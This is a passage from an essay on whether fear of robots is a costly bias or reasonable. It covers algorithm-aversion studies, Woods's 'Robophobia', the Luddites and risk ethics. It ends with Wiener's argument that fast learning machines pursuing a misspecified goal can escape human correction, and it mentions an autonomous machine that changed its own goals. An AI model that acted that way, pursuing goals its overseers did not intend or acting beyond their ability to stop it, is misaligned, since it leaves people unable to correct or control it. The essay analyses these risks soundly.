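This research is limited as an explanation of fear because it measures comfort, opinions about service and moral concern. A hotel guest can prefer a human receptionist without thinking the robot is dangerous. De Freitas and colleagues also asked about robots that people could only imagine, so it's unclear how much the results apply to the machines people meet now.

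If people fear robots because they want humans to be special, the fear should be weaker where people care less about the distinction between humans and machines. In 2004 Frédéric Kaplan, who worked at a Sony laboratory in Paris, made a similar argument about Japan. In the passage Blair quotes, Kaplan says Westerners understand themselves by comparison with machines, so technological progress challenges their sense of what makes humans special, whereas in Japan "machines do not seem to affect human specificity". Blair adds that Shinto and Buddhism encourage people to blur the line between nature and human products, and concludes that the Japanese are unafraid of newer, more capable robots.

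Cross-cultural studies give little support to that conclusion. Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues gave the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale to 467 people from seven countries, and reported in 2007 that the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Americans had the most positive attitudes and Mexicans the most negative. About half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample did not represent their countries well.

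In 2009 Karl MacDorman and his colleagues compared attitudes toward robots among academics at a Japanese university and an American one. They asked direct questions and also used timed sorting tasks, which can pick up associations that people don't report. The Japanese academics had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated humans more strongly with pleasant things and robots more strongly with weapons.

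Academics and robot-dog enthusiasts don't represent whole nations, and Kaplan may still be right that Japanese people draw the line between natural and artificial differently. But if he is right and Japanese people are still about as wary of robots as Americans, the wish to be special is probably not the main cause of the fear.

### Robots in fiction

People first met robots on the stage. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", based on a Czech word for forced labour, in his play *R.U.R.*, which premiered in 1921. His robots are artificial workers who look human, and they rebel and wipe out almost all of humanity. Mary Shelley had told an earlier version of the story in *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a scientist makes a creature, abandons it in horror and eventually dies because of it.

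Isaac Asimov called the fear of artificial humans the "Frankenstein complex". In his stories, manufacturers usually build robots that cannot harm people, but the public fears them anyway. In "Little Lost Robot", however, the people in charge secretly weaken the rule against harming humans in a few robots, and one of these becomes dangerous. The public knows nothing about this, so its fear is no better supported than Owen's fear of the arm in the north hall, even though it is closer to the truth than the official reassurances.

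Fiction could cause fear of robots because people who have never worked with one have few examples to draw on, so they may base their idea of robots on a memorable film. Liang and Lee found that fear of robots varied with exposure to science fiction, which fits this explanation, but their survey can't show whether films change people's attitudes or people with certain attitudes choose certain films. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) hypothesizes that media framing shapes people's views of AI, along with their knowledge and how close they are to the technology.

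Some experimental evidence suggests that a story can make robots less frightening. Martina Mara and Markus Appel had people read a science fiction story before meeting a humanlike robot, and reported in 2015 that these people found the robot less eerie than others did. The story may have helped the readers make sense of a strange object. If so, the effect of fiction depends on which story people read, and the hours someone spends on science fiction are a poor measure of it.

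Fabrizio Gilardi and his fellow political scientists at the University of Zurich studied how people react to apocalyptic warnings about AI. Huber reports that people who encountered the warnings remained aware of the harms that AI does now. This suggests that people can think about a robot uprising without forgetting about biased hiring software, though they may react differently to a film than to a warning presented as fact.

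The bigger problem with blaming fiction for the fear is that writers may choose killer robots because audiences already find them frightening. The first audiences of *R.U.R.* had never seen a play or film about robots, yet the plot presumably frightened them too. Fiction probably supplies some of what people fear, such as an uprising, but something else must explain why they find that idea so easy to believe.

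### Projection

One possible explanation is projection, which in psychoanalysis means attributing to someone else a feeling or trait that one can't accept in oneself. Szollosy (2015), in *Why are we afraid of robots?*, uses this idea to explain the humanoid monsters of fiction and film. He thinks we can learn little from them about the future of robotics, but a great deal about the anxieties of contemporary society. In his view, robots become frightening because they are "unsuitable containers" for what people project into them, and part of what people fear is their own idealisation of reason, science and technology. A coldly logical killer robot, for example, would be an exaggerated form of the rationality its audience admires.

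Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, applies a related idea from literary theory, that fear of a monster is really fear of the self. The idea fits some of his examples well, such as a teacher who resists AI but may really be afraid of looking incompetent, but it fits others badly. Tlili suggests that biased AI makes people uncomfortable because it reminds them of society's prejudices, and he mentions facial recognition systems that make more errors with women and people of colour. Fear of the self does not explain why a Black man might worry that the police will arrest him because of such an error.

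Szollosy and Tlili interpret culture rather than report experiments, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against their interpretations. Projection could explain both hatred of robots, as people projecting what they dislike in themselves, and love of robots, as people projecting what they like. It may help a critic understand why film robots are so often cold and rational, but it is much less useful for explaining why one worker is afraid of a robot arm and the worker beside her isn't.

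### Which causes would remain if robots were harmless

These causes of fear do not depend on robots being dangerous. If robots looked and behaved much as they do now but had never hurt anyone and never would, an android with slightly wrong eyes would still be eerie, and a machine that seemed to feel would still unnerve people. Some people would still want humans to be special. *R.U.R.* would have the same plot, and audiences could project the same anxieties onto it. A fear that came only from these causes would therefore not show how dangerous robots are.

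Novelty is harder to classify as a psychological or a rational source of fear. People would be wary of unfamiliar machines even if all robots were harmless, but a new machine also has a shorter safety record, so some wariness is a reasonable response to missing evidence. Dread is also partly psychological and partly rational. People can feel horror at something harmless, but dread can also reflect judgments about whether anyone can control a technology and how many people it could kill at once, and those judgments may be correct.

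Of the causes of the fear, perceived autonomy is the most likely to be connected to actual safety. If a machine can start itself and change its own goals, its operators will find it harder to predict and perhaps harder to stop. The autonomous Corion, for example, stopped doing its job and did something else. Participants who read about it may have disliked the idea of an independent machine, or they may have made a sensible inference about control. A study could test this by describing two equally autonomous machines and telling people that only one has an off switch that always works. If people feared both machines equally, they would probably be reacting to autonomy itself. If they feared the one with the switch less, they would be responding at least partly to whether someone could stop it.

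Even so, people respond to the autonomy they perceive, which may not match what the machine can do. A toy that moves unexpectedly can seem to have a will of its own. The arm in Ruth's hall is dangerous because its sensor is faulty, and it would be just as dangerous if it only repeated one fixed movement.

Better measurement could help to separate these reactions. In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) developed a 12-item measure of how dangerous people think a robot is. They found a general factor and four narrower ones: affective states, physical vulnerability, ominousness and cognitive readiness. A small android with a creepy face might score high on ominousness, while scores for physical vulnerability presumably depend more on a robot's size, strength and speed. If researchers compared these ratings with the injuries each kind of robot causes, they could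 see which parts of the fear track danger.

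## The case that fear of robots is a costly bias

If fear of robots leads people to turn down machines that would diagnose them more accurately or drive them more safely, some of them will get hurt. In *Robophobia* (2022), the law professor Andrew Keane Woods argues that this already happens in hospitals, in courts and on the roads. Some baseless fears do little harm. Someone who finds lifelike androids eerie, for example, can usually avoid them easily.

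### Woods's argument

Woods defines robophobia as "a bias against robots, algorithms, and other nonhuman deciders". He calls all of these robots, so the term covers a bail program on a server as well as a machine with a body. He objects to the bias because it harms people by leading to worse decisions about them, and he leaves aside whether robots deserve fair treatment.

Woods wants people to ask whether a machine that makes a mistake is still safer than the person who would otherwise do the job, rather than just whether it is safe, as they tend to. *Our Robophobia* (Woods, 2020), a short version of his argument, compares people who reject imperfect machines with parents who refuse the measles vaccine because it carries some risk. Going without the vaccine is riskier, and an unvaccinated child can infect other people's children. Similarly, he argues that many more people would die if driverless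 cars were kept off the road until they were nearly perfect.

Woods divides the bias into five types:

- Higher performance standards: people expect a machine to do better than a human, and often to be perfect. Patients, for example, are less tolerant of mistakes by robot doctors than by human ones.
- Higher process standards: many people want algorithms to explain their decisions fully, although human judges regularly issue orders without giving reasons.
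- Harsher judgement: in one survey, judges held autonomous vehicles more responsible than human-driven cars for the same conduct, and awarded more damages to the people they injured.
- Distrust: people have less confidence in a machine before it decides, and second-guess it more afterwards.
- Priority for human decisions: people want a "human in the loop", meaning someone who takes part in the decision, whether or not this improves the result.

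Woods illustrates distrust with the example of ordering a ride through an app. The car arrives with a driver you have never met, whose safety record you know almost nothing about, and you get in without hesitation. Now suppose the car arrives without a driver. If you would hesitate, Woods says, you distrust machines, since in both cases the company behind the app has a strong incentive not to put you in danger.

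The passenger's hesitation about the driverless car may not show bias. She knows nothing about the human driver, but she has probably ridden safely with many strangers, and she knows that a driver who crashes may die too. She may have no such experience of driverless cars. Her hesitation could then be reasonable given what she knows, like Dilip's fear of the harmless arm, even if the driverless car is safer. It would be better evidence of bias if she had seen reliable safety figures for both human drivers and driverless cars and still hesitated.

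### Testing the explanations as justifications

Woods considers seven explanations of robophobia. Machines are unfamiliar, and it is hard to see how they reach decisions. People fear losing control and losing their jobs, and some robots disgust them. People also hope a human will make a perfect decision, and they overrate human judgement in general. Woods asks whether each explanation also justifies preferring a human.

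Opacity does seem to put people off algorithms, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists it among the many proposed causes of their aversion. Woods replies that some of this opacity comes from commercial secrecy, not from the decision-maker being a machine. Researchers are also getting better at interpreting what algorithms do. But his main point is that opacity counts against a machine only if the human alternative is less opaque. A loan officer may not know why she turned an applicant down, or may lie about it, and then the applicant knows no more than if an opaque algorithm had decided.

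This seems right, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. If a bank can make its program's decisions explainable, customers may reasonably demand that it do so, even if it can't do the same for its staff's decisions.

Woods's treatment of loss of control is less convincing. He compares it to the fear of flying, which therapists can treat by pointing out that passengers chose to board the plane and so control how they travel, though not the flight itself. He also discusses Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early warning system reported an incoming American missile in 1983. Petrov had "a funny feeling" in his gut that the system was wrong, and he was right. Woods thinks people tell this story because it confirms what they already fear. In his view, there is little evidence of runaway automated systems, and the improvements that automation has brought to decisions far outweigh it.

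The flying comparison works for people who can choose whether to use the machine, but defendants can't choose whether a court uses a bail program. Petrov's case is hard to dismiss as one anecdote among many successes, because a single failure of that kind could have started a nuclear war. The error rate is a poor way to assess a system whose worst mistake could kill millions.

Woods considers the other explanations more briefly. Unfamiliarity should wear off, he says, but experience of a machine sometimes makes people trust it less. He thinks the evidence doesn't support fears of mass unemployment. Disgust is not a good reason to reject a machine, since it could also make a patient refuse the best doctor because she dislikes his jewellery. People who hope for a perfect human decision give up a better average result for a small chance of a perfect one, and overconfidence is a mistake by definition.

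Even if Woods is right about all seven, wariness may still be justified for reasons not on the list. He gives three himself, one of which is equality. If driverless cars reduced deaths overall but killed more people in one group, a government might reasonably reject them. Woods adds that groups whom doctors have used as experimental subjects, such as the Black men in the Tuskegee syphilis study, have reason to be wary of new medical technology.

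He also thinks it matters who controls the machines. A company could make people dependent on it by offering an algorithm that helps everyone who uses it. His last reason is that people sometimes rely on machines too much. Some accept an answer merely because it came from a computer, which is called automation bias, and some blame self-driving cars less than human drivers for the same crash.

Woods concludes that none of this justifies a negative reaction as widespread as the one he describes. He may be right, but the reasons based on equality and control don't depend on how accurate the machine is, so evidence that it outperforms humans doesn't rebut them.

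### Statistical and clinical prediction

Evidence that people reject better decisions is much older than modern robots. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what people will do. In clinical prediction, an expert judges the case herself. In statistical prediction, someone puts the facts into a formula or looks them up in a table. Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the statistical method did better.

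Later research supported Meehl. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies about health and behaviour in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's recollection that clinical psychologists met Meehl's ideas with "hostility and disbelief".

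Meehl's finding gives Woods a good argument against relying on intuition in tasks like deciding whom to parole. But it is narrower than Woods's subject, because it comes from forecasting tasks with a definite answer, and many of the "algorithms" were simple formulas. It doesn't show that a robot can safely lift a patient out of bed, or establish what a court owes a defendant besides an accurate forecast.

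### What happens when people see an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues wanted to know why people choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. In their first study, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They had to predict how well real past students had done, using eight facts about each, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

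The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students, along with the students' actual results. Another made its own predictions and saw how accurate they were. A third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions for ten more students or on their own. Each prediction close enough to the actual result earned a dollar.

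People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it, but seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves. This also happened in two online studies, where people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and in a study where the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. Their errors were 15–29% larger when predicting students' success and almost twice as large when ranking states.

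Of the people who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Among only those who had seen the model do better, the effect was still statistically significant in three of the four studies that could test it.

It was reasonable for people to think less of the model after seeing it at work, because they had expected too much of it. In the larger of the online studies, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, while the human average was about 2. People who had watched both still expected the model to get more exact answers than they would, yet many bet on themselves anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people choose a human in the hope of a perfect decision, although Woods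 cites later studies that support that idea.

Participants also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from their mistakes. This was a poor reason to forgive human errors in the study, because participants got no feedback during the ten predictions that counted and so could not learn from their errors. It can be a good reason in other settings, since a new employee may improve while a fixed formula will not.

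These experiments show a costly mistake, but Woods exaggerates its size when he writes that people "immediately and almost completely lose faith" in an algorithm after seeing it err. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. The reluctance also seems fairly easy to overcome. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, which fits Woods's explanation that people dislike losing control.

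### Probability neglect

Another mistake is what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. When people have strong feelings about a possible outcome, they react to how bad it is and ignore how likely it is. Someone who imagines a driverless car running over a child may be just as frightened whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. If so, telling her that the cars have become safer will not reassure her, and she may support a ban that leaves more children in danger from human drivers.

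Probability neglect alone can't explain why people would fear a self-driving car more than a human driver, since it is just as horrible when a human driver runs over a child. Something must make the self-driving car's accident easier to imagine. Woods suggests that news coverage is a likely cause, because crashes involving self-driving cars make national and international news while most ordinary crashes get no coverage. The two mistakes could reinforce each other, as news coverage makes a rare accident vivid and people neglect how rare it is.

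Sunstein's idea is also easy to misuse. A large enough harm deserves attention even if it is unlikely, as Petrov's case shows, so worrying about an unlikely disaster is not in itself probability neglect. We would have to show that the worry would stay the same if the disaster became much more or less likely. Dan Kahan, another legal scholar, replies to Sunstein that apparent mistakes about risk often express people's values.

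### When people prefer the algorithm

If people were simply biased against machines, they would give less weight to advice they think comes from one. Logg and colleagues tested this by giving people identical advice and changing only the label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound too low, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a group of earlier participants, and could change their guess.

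People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues call this "algorithm appreciation". They found it again when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would be attracted to another. They asked 119 academic researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected the opposite.

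The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model's predictions also had more confidence in it than in human forecasters. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 experiments as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, when the experiments are about how people respond after an algorithm errs.

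Some apparent distrust of machines may really be overconfidence. When Logg and colleagues had people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. In another experiment, 70 U.S. national security professionals gave little weight to advice from an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who got the same advice. But the professionals also gave little weight to advice from humans. Similarly, a doctor who ignores a diagnostic program may also ignore her colleagues.

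Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), to try to reconcile the conflicting results. MIT Sloan reports that it covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. For each study, coders rated how capable people think AI is at the task and how much the task needs personalization, meaning attention to what is particular about an individual. People preferred AI when they thought that it was more capable than humans and that the task didn't need personalization, as in forecasting a product's sales. Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI if either condition isn't met.

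This makes it hard to argue that people have a general bias against nonhuman decision-makers, since they seem to judge machines task by task. Woods could reply that they often judge wrongly, because the framework concerns what people think AI can do, not what it can do. A patient might underestimate a program that detects skin cancer, or believe that her typical case needs personal attention. But this patient has mistaken beliefs, and better information may change her mind. A patient who accepts that the program is more accurate and still refuses it is a better example of what Woods has in mind.

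### Preferring a human without being afraid

Much of the evidence for robophobia isn't about fear. The people who bet on their own predictions instead of a statistical model's stood to lose a few dollars, and nothing suggests the model frightened them. Lawyers who would rather read documents themselves than use a program are probably not afraid of it either. Woods acknowledges that reluctance to trust an algorithm and fear of killer robots probably have different, if overlapping, motives, but says he groups them because in each case people misuse nonhuman decision-makers.

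That is a sensible way to organise a legal argument, but it limits what Woods can conclude about fear. People may be wrong to ignore a forecasting formula without being wrong to fear a robot arm. Probability neglect bears more directly on fear, but most of Woods's evidence comes from studies of trust and choice.

Some people may also prefer a human without being mistaken about anything. A patient may know that a human doctor is less accurate and still want somebody who can sympathise with her. Woods accepts this when the patient alone bears the risk, but he thinks such cases are rarer than people suppose. He imagines Alfred, who prefers human doctors and takes his child to one too. Alfred also drives himself to work because he doesn't trust self-driving cars, and at work he ignores the bank's algorithm and decides on loans by intuition. His child, other road users and the bank's investors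 all bear some of the risk of his choices.

Alfred's case shows that a preference can harm others, which is a reason to limit it, but it doesn't show that the preference is a bias. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson think that only humans should be judges because only humans can be defendants, and they would knowingly give up some accuracy to keep humans involved in some decisions. Woods counts their view as part of the same scepticism about machines, but he admits that his approach rejects any right to have a human do certain tasks. Someone who believes in such a right disagrees with Woods about what courts are for, and comparing error rates won't resolve that disagreement.

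### Errors that repeat across every copy

Woods treats higher standards for machines as a bias, but he concedes that one bad algorithm, repeated over millions of decisions, will do more damage than one bad human decision-maker. This difference could justify a higher standard even for a machine that makes no more mistakes than a person.

Suppose that loan officers wrongly reject 5% of good applicants and make their mistakes independently. A good applicant who tries three banks has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being wrongly rejected by all three (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). Now suppose all three banks switch to the same program, which also wrongly rejects 5%. If it gives her the same answer at each bank, her chance of being rejected by all three is 1 in 20, which is 400 times higher. The average error rate hasn't changed, but all three banks now wrongly reject the same applicants.

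Real loan officers share prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent and the true difference would be smaller. Repetition also has an advantage, because an engineer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once, which is impossible with loan officers. Woods similarly argues that machines improve faster than people. He would even consider allowing driverless cars that are 20% worse than human drivers, if putting them on the road would soon make them much better. But the people killed in the meantime would not benefit, and the improvement would be only a prediction when the government let the cars on the road.

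These considerations support more testing before a machine goes into use, and keeping an alternative for people affected by its mistakes. They don't support demanding perfection, which would rule out the program even if it wrongly rejected only one applicant in a million. Woods himself accepts that a higher standard can make sense when we lack information about how an algorithm performs.

His most radical proposal is harder to reconcile with this point. He thinks that because people supervise machines badly, a machine alone may be safer than a person alone, and the two together may be the most dangerous arrangement. In those cases he would consider removing the person. Little may be lost if the person has stopped paying attention, but someone still has to notice when every copy of a machine is making the same mistake. In the warehouse, only the north hall arm had a faulty sensor. If the fault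 had been in the software that both arms run, Dilip would have been in as much danger as Ruth, and so would workers in every other warehouse with the same model.

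## The case that fear of robots is reasonable

A machine may take someone's job, expose people to risks they never agreed to, or carry out its instructions in a way its designers did not intend. Each of these possibilities supports a different argument that fear of machines can be reasonable. Someone can accept all three arguments and still agree with Woods that people often turn down machines that would serve them better.

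### Resistance as information about the technology

People have long described opposition to new machines as a kind of illness. In *Technophobia*, the social psychologist Bauer (1995) gives the example of "siderodromophobia", a nineteenth-century label for bad reactions to railways, including agitation at the sight of a passing locomotive. A century later, some Americans explained opposition to nuclear power as "nuclear phobia". Bauer thinks such labels misdescribe resistance as a symptom in the person, when it may be information about the technology.

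His main target is "cyberphobia", a supposed phobia of computers. He counted 298 publications from 1980 to 1992 on it and on related terms such as "computer anxiety". Psychologists diagnosed it with questionnaires that asked, for example, how anxious people would feel reading a computer manual, or how often they thought "I hate this machine" while using a computer. The treatment, which included relaxation, desensitisation and a support group, halved people's scores on average.

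Bauer doubts the diagnosis. Clinicians are supposed to look at a patient's behaviour and bodily reactions before diagnosing a phobia, but these psychologists relied on the questionnaires alone. When they tested first-year students around the world, 25% of the Americans, 60% of the Japanese and 100% of the Indonesians were classed as phobic, yet even the most common phobias affect no more than about 8% of people in a year. The Indonesian students had little experience of computers, and they may also have answered questionnaires differently from the Californians on whom the psychologists had calibrated the test.

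Bauer also objects that the diagnosis blames the user. Suppose a bank clerk dreads a new program because it keeps deleting her work. A therapist could teach her to stay calm, and her score would fall, but the program would still delete her work. So successful treatment doesn't show that the problem was in the clerk. He accepts that therapy may help some individuals, but he wants engineers to try changing the design first.

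In an essay in his collection *Resistance to new technology* (1995), Bauer compares resistance with acute pain, which signals that something is going wrong and makes people pay attention and change what they are doing. He looked for the same effect in a software project that a large Swiss bank ran from 1983 to 1991. Using project documents and interviews, he traced how the reactions of staff in local banks had influenced the programmers at the centre. He argues that resistance drew the programmers' attention to problems they had not expected.

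The obvious objection is that pain can mislead. People feel pain in limbs they have lost, and some serious diseases don't hurt until it is too late. In the same way, people may resist a good machine and welcome a bad one. Bauer can reply that resistance is a sign of a mismatch between people and a machine, and that the users may have misunderstood the machine as easily as the designers misunderstood the users. This is a sensible reply, but it weakens his claim. Resistance becomes a reason to inspect the machine, but the inspection may find nothing wrong. Calling the clerk a technophobe is wrong because it gives people an excuse not to inspect the machine.

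### What the Luddites objected to

People now use "Luddite" as an insult for anyone who irrationally opposes technology. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. In a chapter of Bauer's collection, the historian Adrian Randall argues that they and other machine breakers of the period had good reasons for what they did.

The Luddites were not simply afraid of anything new. Manufacturers in parts of Yorkshire and Wiltshire had used gig mills, which raise the nap on woollen cloth, on coarse cloth for over a century. Serious trouble began only when they used the mills on fine cloth in the 1790s. The wide knitting frames that Luddites attacked in the East Midlands had also been in use for decades.

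Workers were selective, too. In the West of England, each stage of making woollen cloth was a separate trade, so a machine that took over one stage could put a whole group of people out of work. In Yorkshire, families and their journeymen made cloth from start to finish in small workshops, and could move to another task when a machine took over part of the work. Randall's comparison of the two regions, and of two cotton-spinning areas, comes close to a natural experiment:

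| Machine | Where | What it threatened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny and scribbling engine (which prepared wool for spinning) | West of England | Entire trades | Riots |
| The same machines | Yorkshire | Part of a workshop's work | Temporary disruption |
| Gig mill and shearing frame (which finished the cloth) | Both regions | The whole trade of cloth finishing | Violent attacks in both |
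| Cotton-spinning machinery | Lancashire | An established spinning trade | Riots in 1779 |
| Similar machinery | East Midlands | No major spinning trade | No riots |

These workers mostly objected to machines where the machines threatened their living, which suggests they were not technophobes, since technophobes should have objected to the same machines everywhere.

Randall reports that new machines together displaced three in four workers in the woollen industry, and that women suffered especially. Threshing machines, which farm labourers attacked in 1830, may have displaced as many as fourteen in fifteen of the people who threshed in barns, in winter, when other work was hard to find. Displaced workers rarely found another job with the same pay and status.

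Workers who broke machines also went on strike and petitioned Parliament, and they usually asked for regulation rather than a complete ban. Lancashire spinners asked for taxes on spinning machines in 1780, and others wanted employers to bring in machinery gradually so that displaced workers had time to find jobs. Even the cloth finishers, who wanted a ban on gig mills, accepted them for coarse cloth. The workers' violence was often controlled. In 1793 the owner of a scribbling engine in Bradford on Avon fired on a crowd and killed three people. The crowd broke his windows and burned the machine, but did not attack him. Exceptions included the murder of a man named Horsfall in 1812, after which the Luddites lost much of their popular support.

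They had some success. After attacks in 1802, Wiltshire manufacturers mostly held off using cloth-finishing machines until after the Napoleonic Wars. But Parliament repealed the old regulations on the woollen industry in 1809, and manufacturers eventually adopted the machines. Randall thinks the resistance may have held back Wiltshire's woollen industry, which was in terminal decline by 1826.

The best argument against the Luddites is that they were wrong about economics. Machines made goods cheaper, and the market grew. The Luddites thought that hand production already supplied everyone who wanted cloth, so machines could only fill the same orders with fewer workers. If resistance to machines had succeeded everywhere, most people today would probably be much poorer.

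This shows that one of their beliefs was false, but not that they were irrational. The belief had been common less than a century earlier, and important economists still held it in the mid-eighteenth century. More importantly, the workers had reason to fear for themselves even without it. A cloth finisher could correctly predict that a shearing frame would make his skills worthless, even if he was wrong about what it would do for the country. His fear of losing his trade was both fitting and warranted. Whether the country should have protected his trade is a separate question, which depends on how to weigh his loss against cheaper cloth for everyone else.

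Randall's history also shows a weakness in Bauer's comparison with pain. The spinning jenny was a disaster for farm labourers' families in the West of England, who relied on what the women earned by spinning, but they did not protest. Randall thinks this was because, unlike the textile workers, they had no tradition of collective protest. If he is right, a lack of resistance is weak evidence that a machine is doing no harm.

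### Fear as a source of moral information

The Luddites knew what they stood to lose, but people can also fear a machine without being able to say why. The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that even such fear can be worth taking seriously. An expected number of deaths doesn't show whether the people in danger accepted the risk, whether somebody else gets the benefits, or whether everyone could die at once. Roeser thinks that emotions such as fear and indignation are partly judgements of value, so they can alert people to these features of a risk.

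Suppose a city has to choose between two fleets of delivery robots. The first will kill about one pedestrian a year, always in a poor district that the robots drive through to reach richer customers. The second is normally harmless, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a software fault will make it kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is one a year for both fleets, so they are equally bad if we consider only expected deaths. People in the poor district may fear the first fleet partly because nobody asked them and they get nothing out of it. Other people may fear the second because it could destroy a whole neighbourhood. Both groups could be right about the probabilities.

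One objection is that a calm official with a checklist could ask about consent, fairness and catastrophe without feeling fear, and might do it better, since a frightened person often can't tell what she is responding to. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead, and she wants people to examine them, partly by drawing on other emotions such as sympathy for those who bear the risk. She also thinks that a person without emotions would poorly understand what matters morally. That is hard to prove, but a more modest claim is plausible. Someone has to decide what belongs on the checklist, and the people who notice that fairness is missing are often those who are afraid.

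### Fears that express values

Sunstein, who described probability neglect, holds that mental shortcuts and social pressures inflate the public's fears. He wants politically insulated experts to regulate risks by weighing costs against benefits. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) reply that he overlooks "cultural cognition", people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit their view of how society should be. They think cultural cognition explains better than Sunstein's theory why individuals differ so much about risks, why experts also disagree, and why political conflict over risk is so intense.

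Two neighbours might read the same report about robots in a local warehouse. One thinks employers have too much power and expects injuries that the company will hide. The other admires people who build businesses and expects few accidents and cheaper deliveries. Better accident figures may not settle their argument, because the neighbours also disagree about what kind of town they want to live in. An expert who decides the matter by comparing costs and benefits may correct a factual mistake, but will also set aside that disagreement. Kahan and colleagues argue that this would detach the law from popular ideas of a good society.

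In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) answers that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality (the limits on people's ability to reason and process information), not an alternative to it. For instance, people may share a fear because those around them have it, so a mistaken fear can spread to many people. Kahan and Slovic (2006) reply in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular views of risk as products of bounded rationality.

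Sunstein seems right about the facts, and Kahan about the values. The first neighbour's distrust of employers may explain why she expects many injuries, but it doesn't make her estimate accurate. If the warehouse turns out to be very safe, she should change her estimate, though she may still object to how much power the company has. Kahan and colleagues want procedures that make regulation both rational and respectful of different worldviews, which they admit is difficult. Like Sunstein, they don't want regulators to accept every popular belief.

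Plainly mistaken fears are a good test of both theories. Fear of flying is a problem for anyone who thinks that fears always carry moral information. Passengers choose to fly and benefit from it, so their fear doesn't seem to reveal any hidden unfairness. Roeser can say that this fear is a mistake, since she claims only that emotions can inform us.

A parent who refuses the measles vaccine because she thinks it is riskier than measles is also mistaken, but her fear may express a value, such as the belief that parents should decide what happens to their children's bodies. A doctor can respect this value by explaining the vaccine and asking for her consent, without pretending that she is right about the risk. Some other fears express bad values, which are harder to respect. An example is people's fear of a family moving in next door because of the family's race.

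A fear is not justified just because it expresses a value or feels like a moral warning. We still have to check whether the estimate of danger is accurate and whether others should respect the value. A patient who thinks a care robot will strangle her is probably wrong, but she may be right that the nurses should have asked her before letting it lift her out of bed.

### Wiener's argument from speed and purpose

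A different argument starts with the machines rather than with anyone's emotions. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues against the common belief that a machine will necessarily stay under human control because people made it.

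Wiener begins with programs that play checkers. A simple program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to those that would have best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reports, such a program could clearly beat its programmer. It had developed a strategy that the programmer had not foreseen and might not understand.

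He next argues that machines can act too fast for people to correct them. Even if people can always work out eventually why a machine did something, this is no use once the machine has finished. An operator can have a working off switch and not know until too late that she should use it. He compares her to a patient with healthy muscles who falls over because he can no longer sense the position of his body.

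Wiener also thinks machines can carry out the purpose people give them too literally. He compares this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a magic charm to wish for £200 and receives exactly that sum as consolation money after his son dies in a factory accident. If a factory owner programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible, he may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles nobody wants. A machine that learns to fight by playing war games might win on points while destroying the country it was supposed to defend.

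Put together, the argument is roughly this:

1. People will sometimes give a machine a purpose that differs from what they really want.
2. A machine that learns can pursue this purpose in ways they did not foresee.
3. If it acts faster than they can understand what it is doing, they may fail to stop it in time.
4. So a machine that works exactly as built can do serious harm.

Wiener concludes that if we can't intervene efficiently, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

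The argument requires all three premises, but it doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Wiener's examples don't always illustrate all three. The bottle factory has a badly stated purpose, but it isn't especially fast. If its owner took six months to notice the bottles piling up, the main cause would be his inattention rather than the machine's speed. The war machine is a better example, because there might be no chance to correct its first mistake.

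### Samuel's refutation

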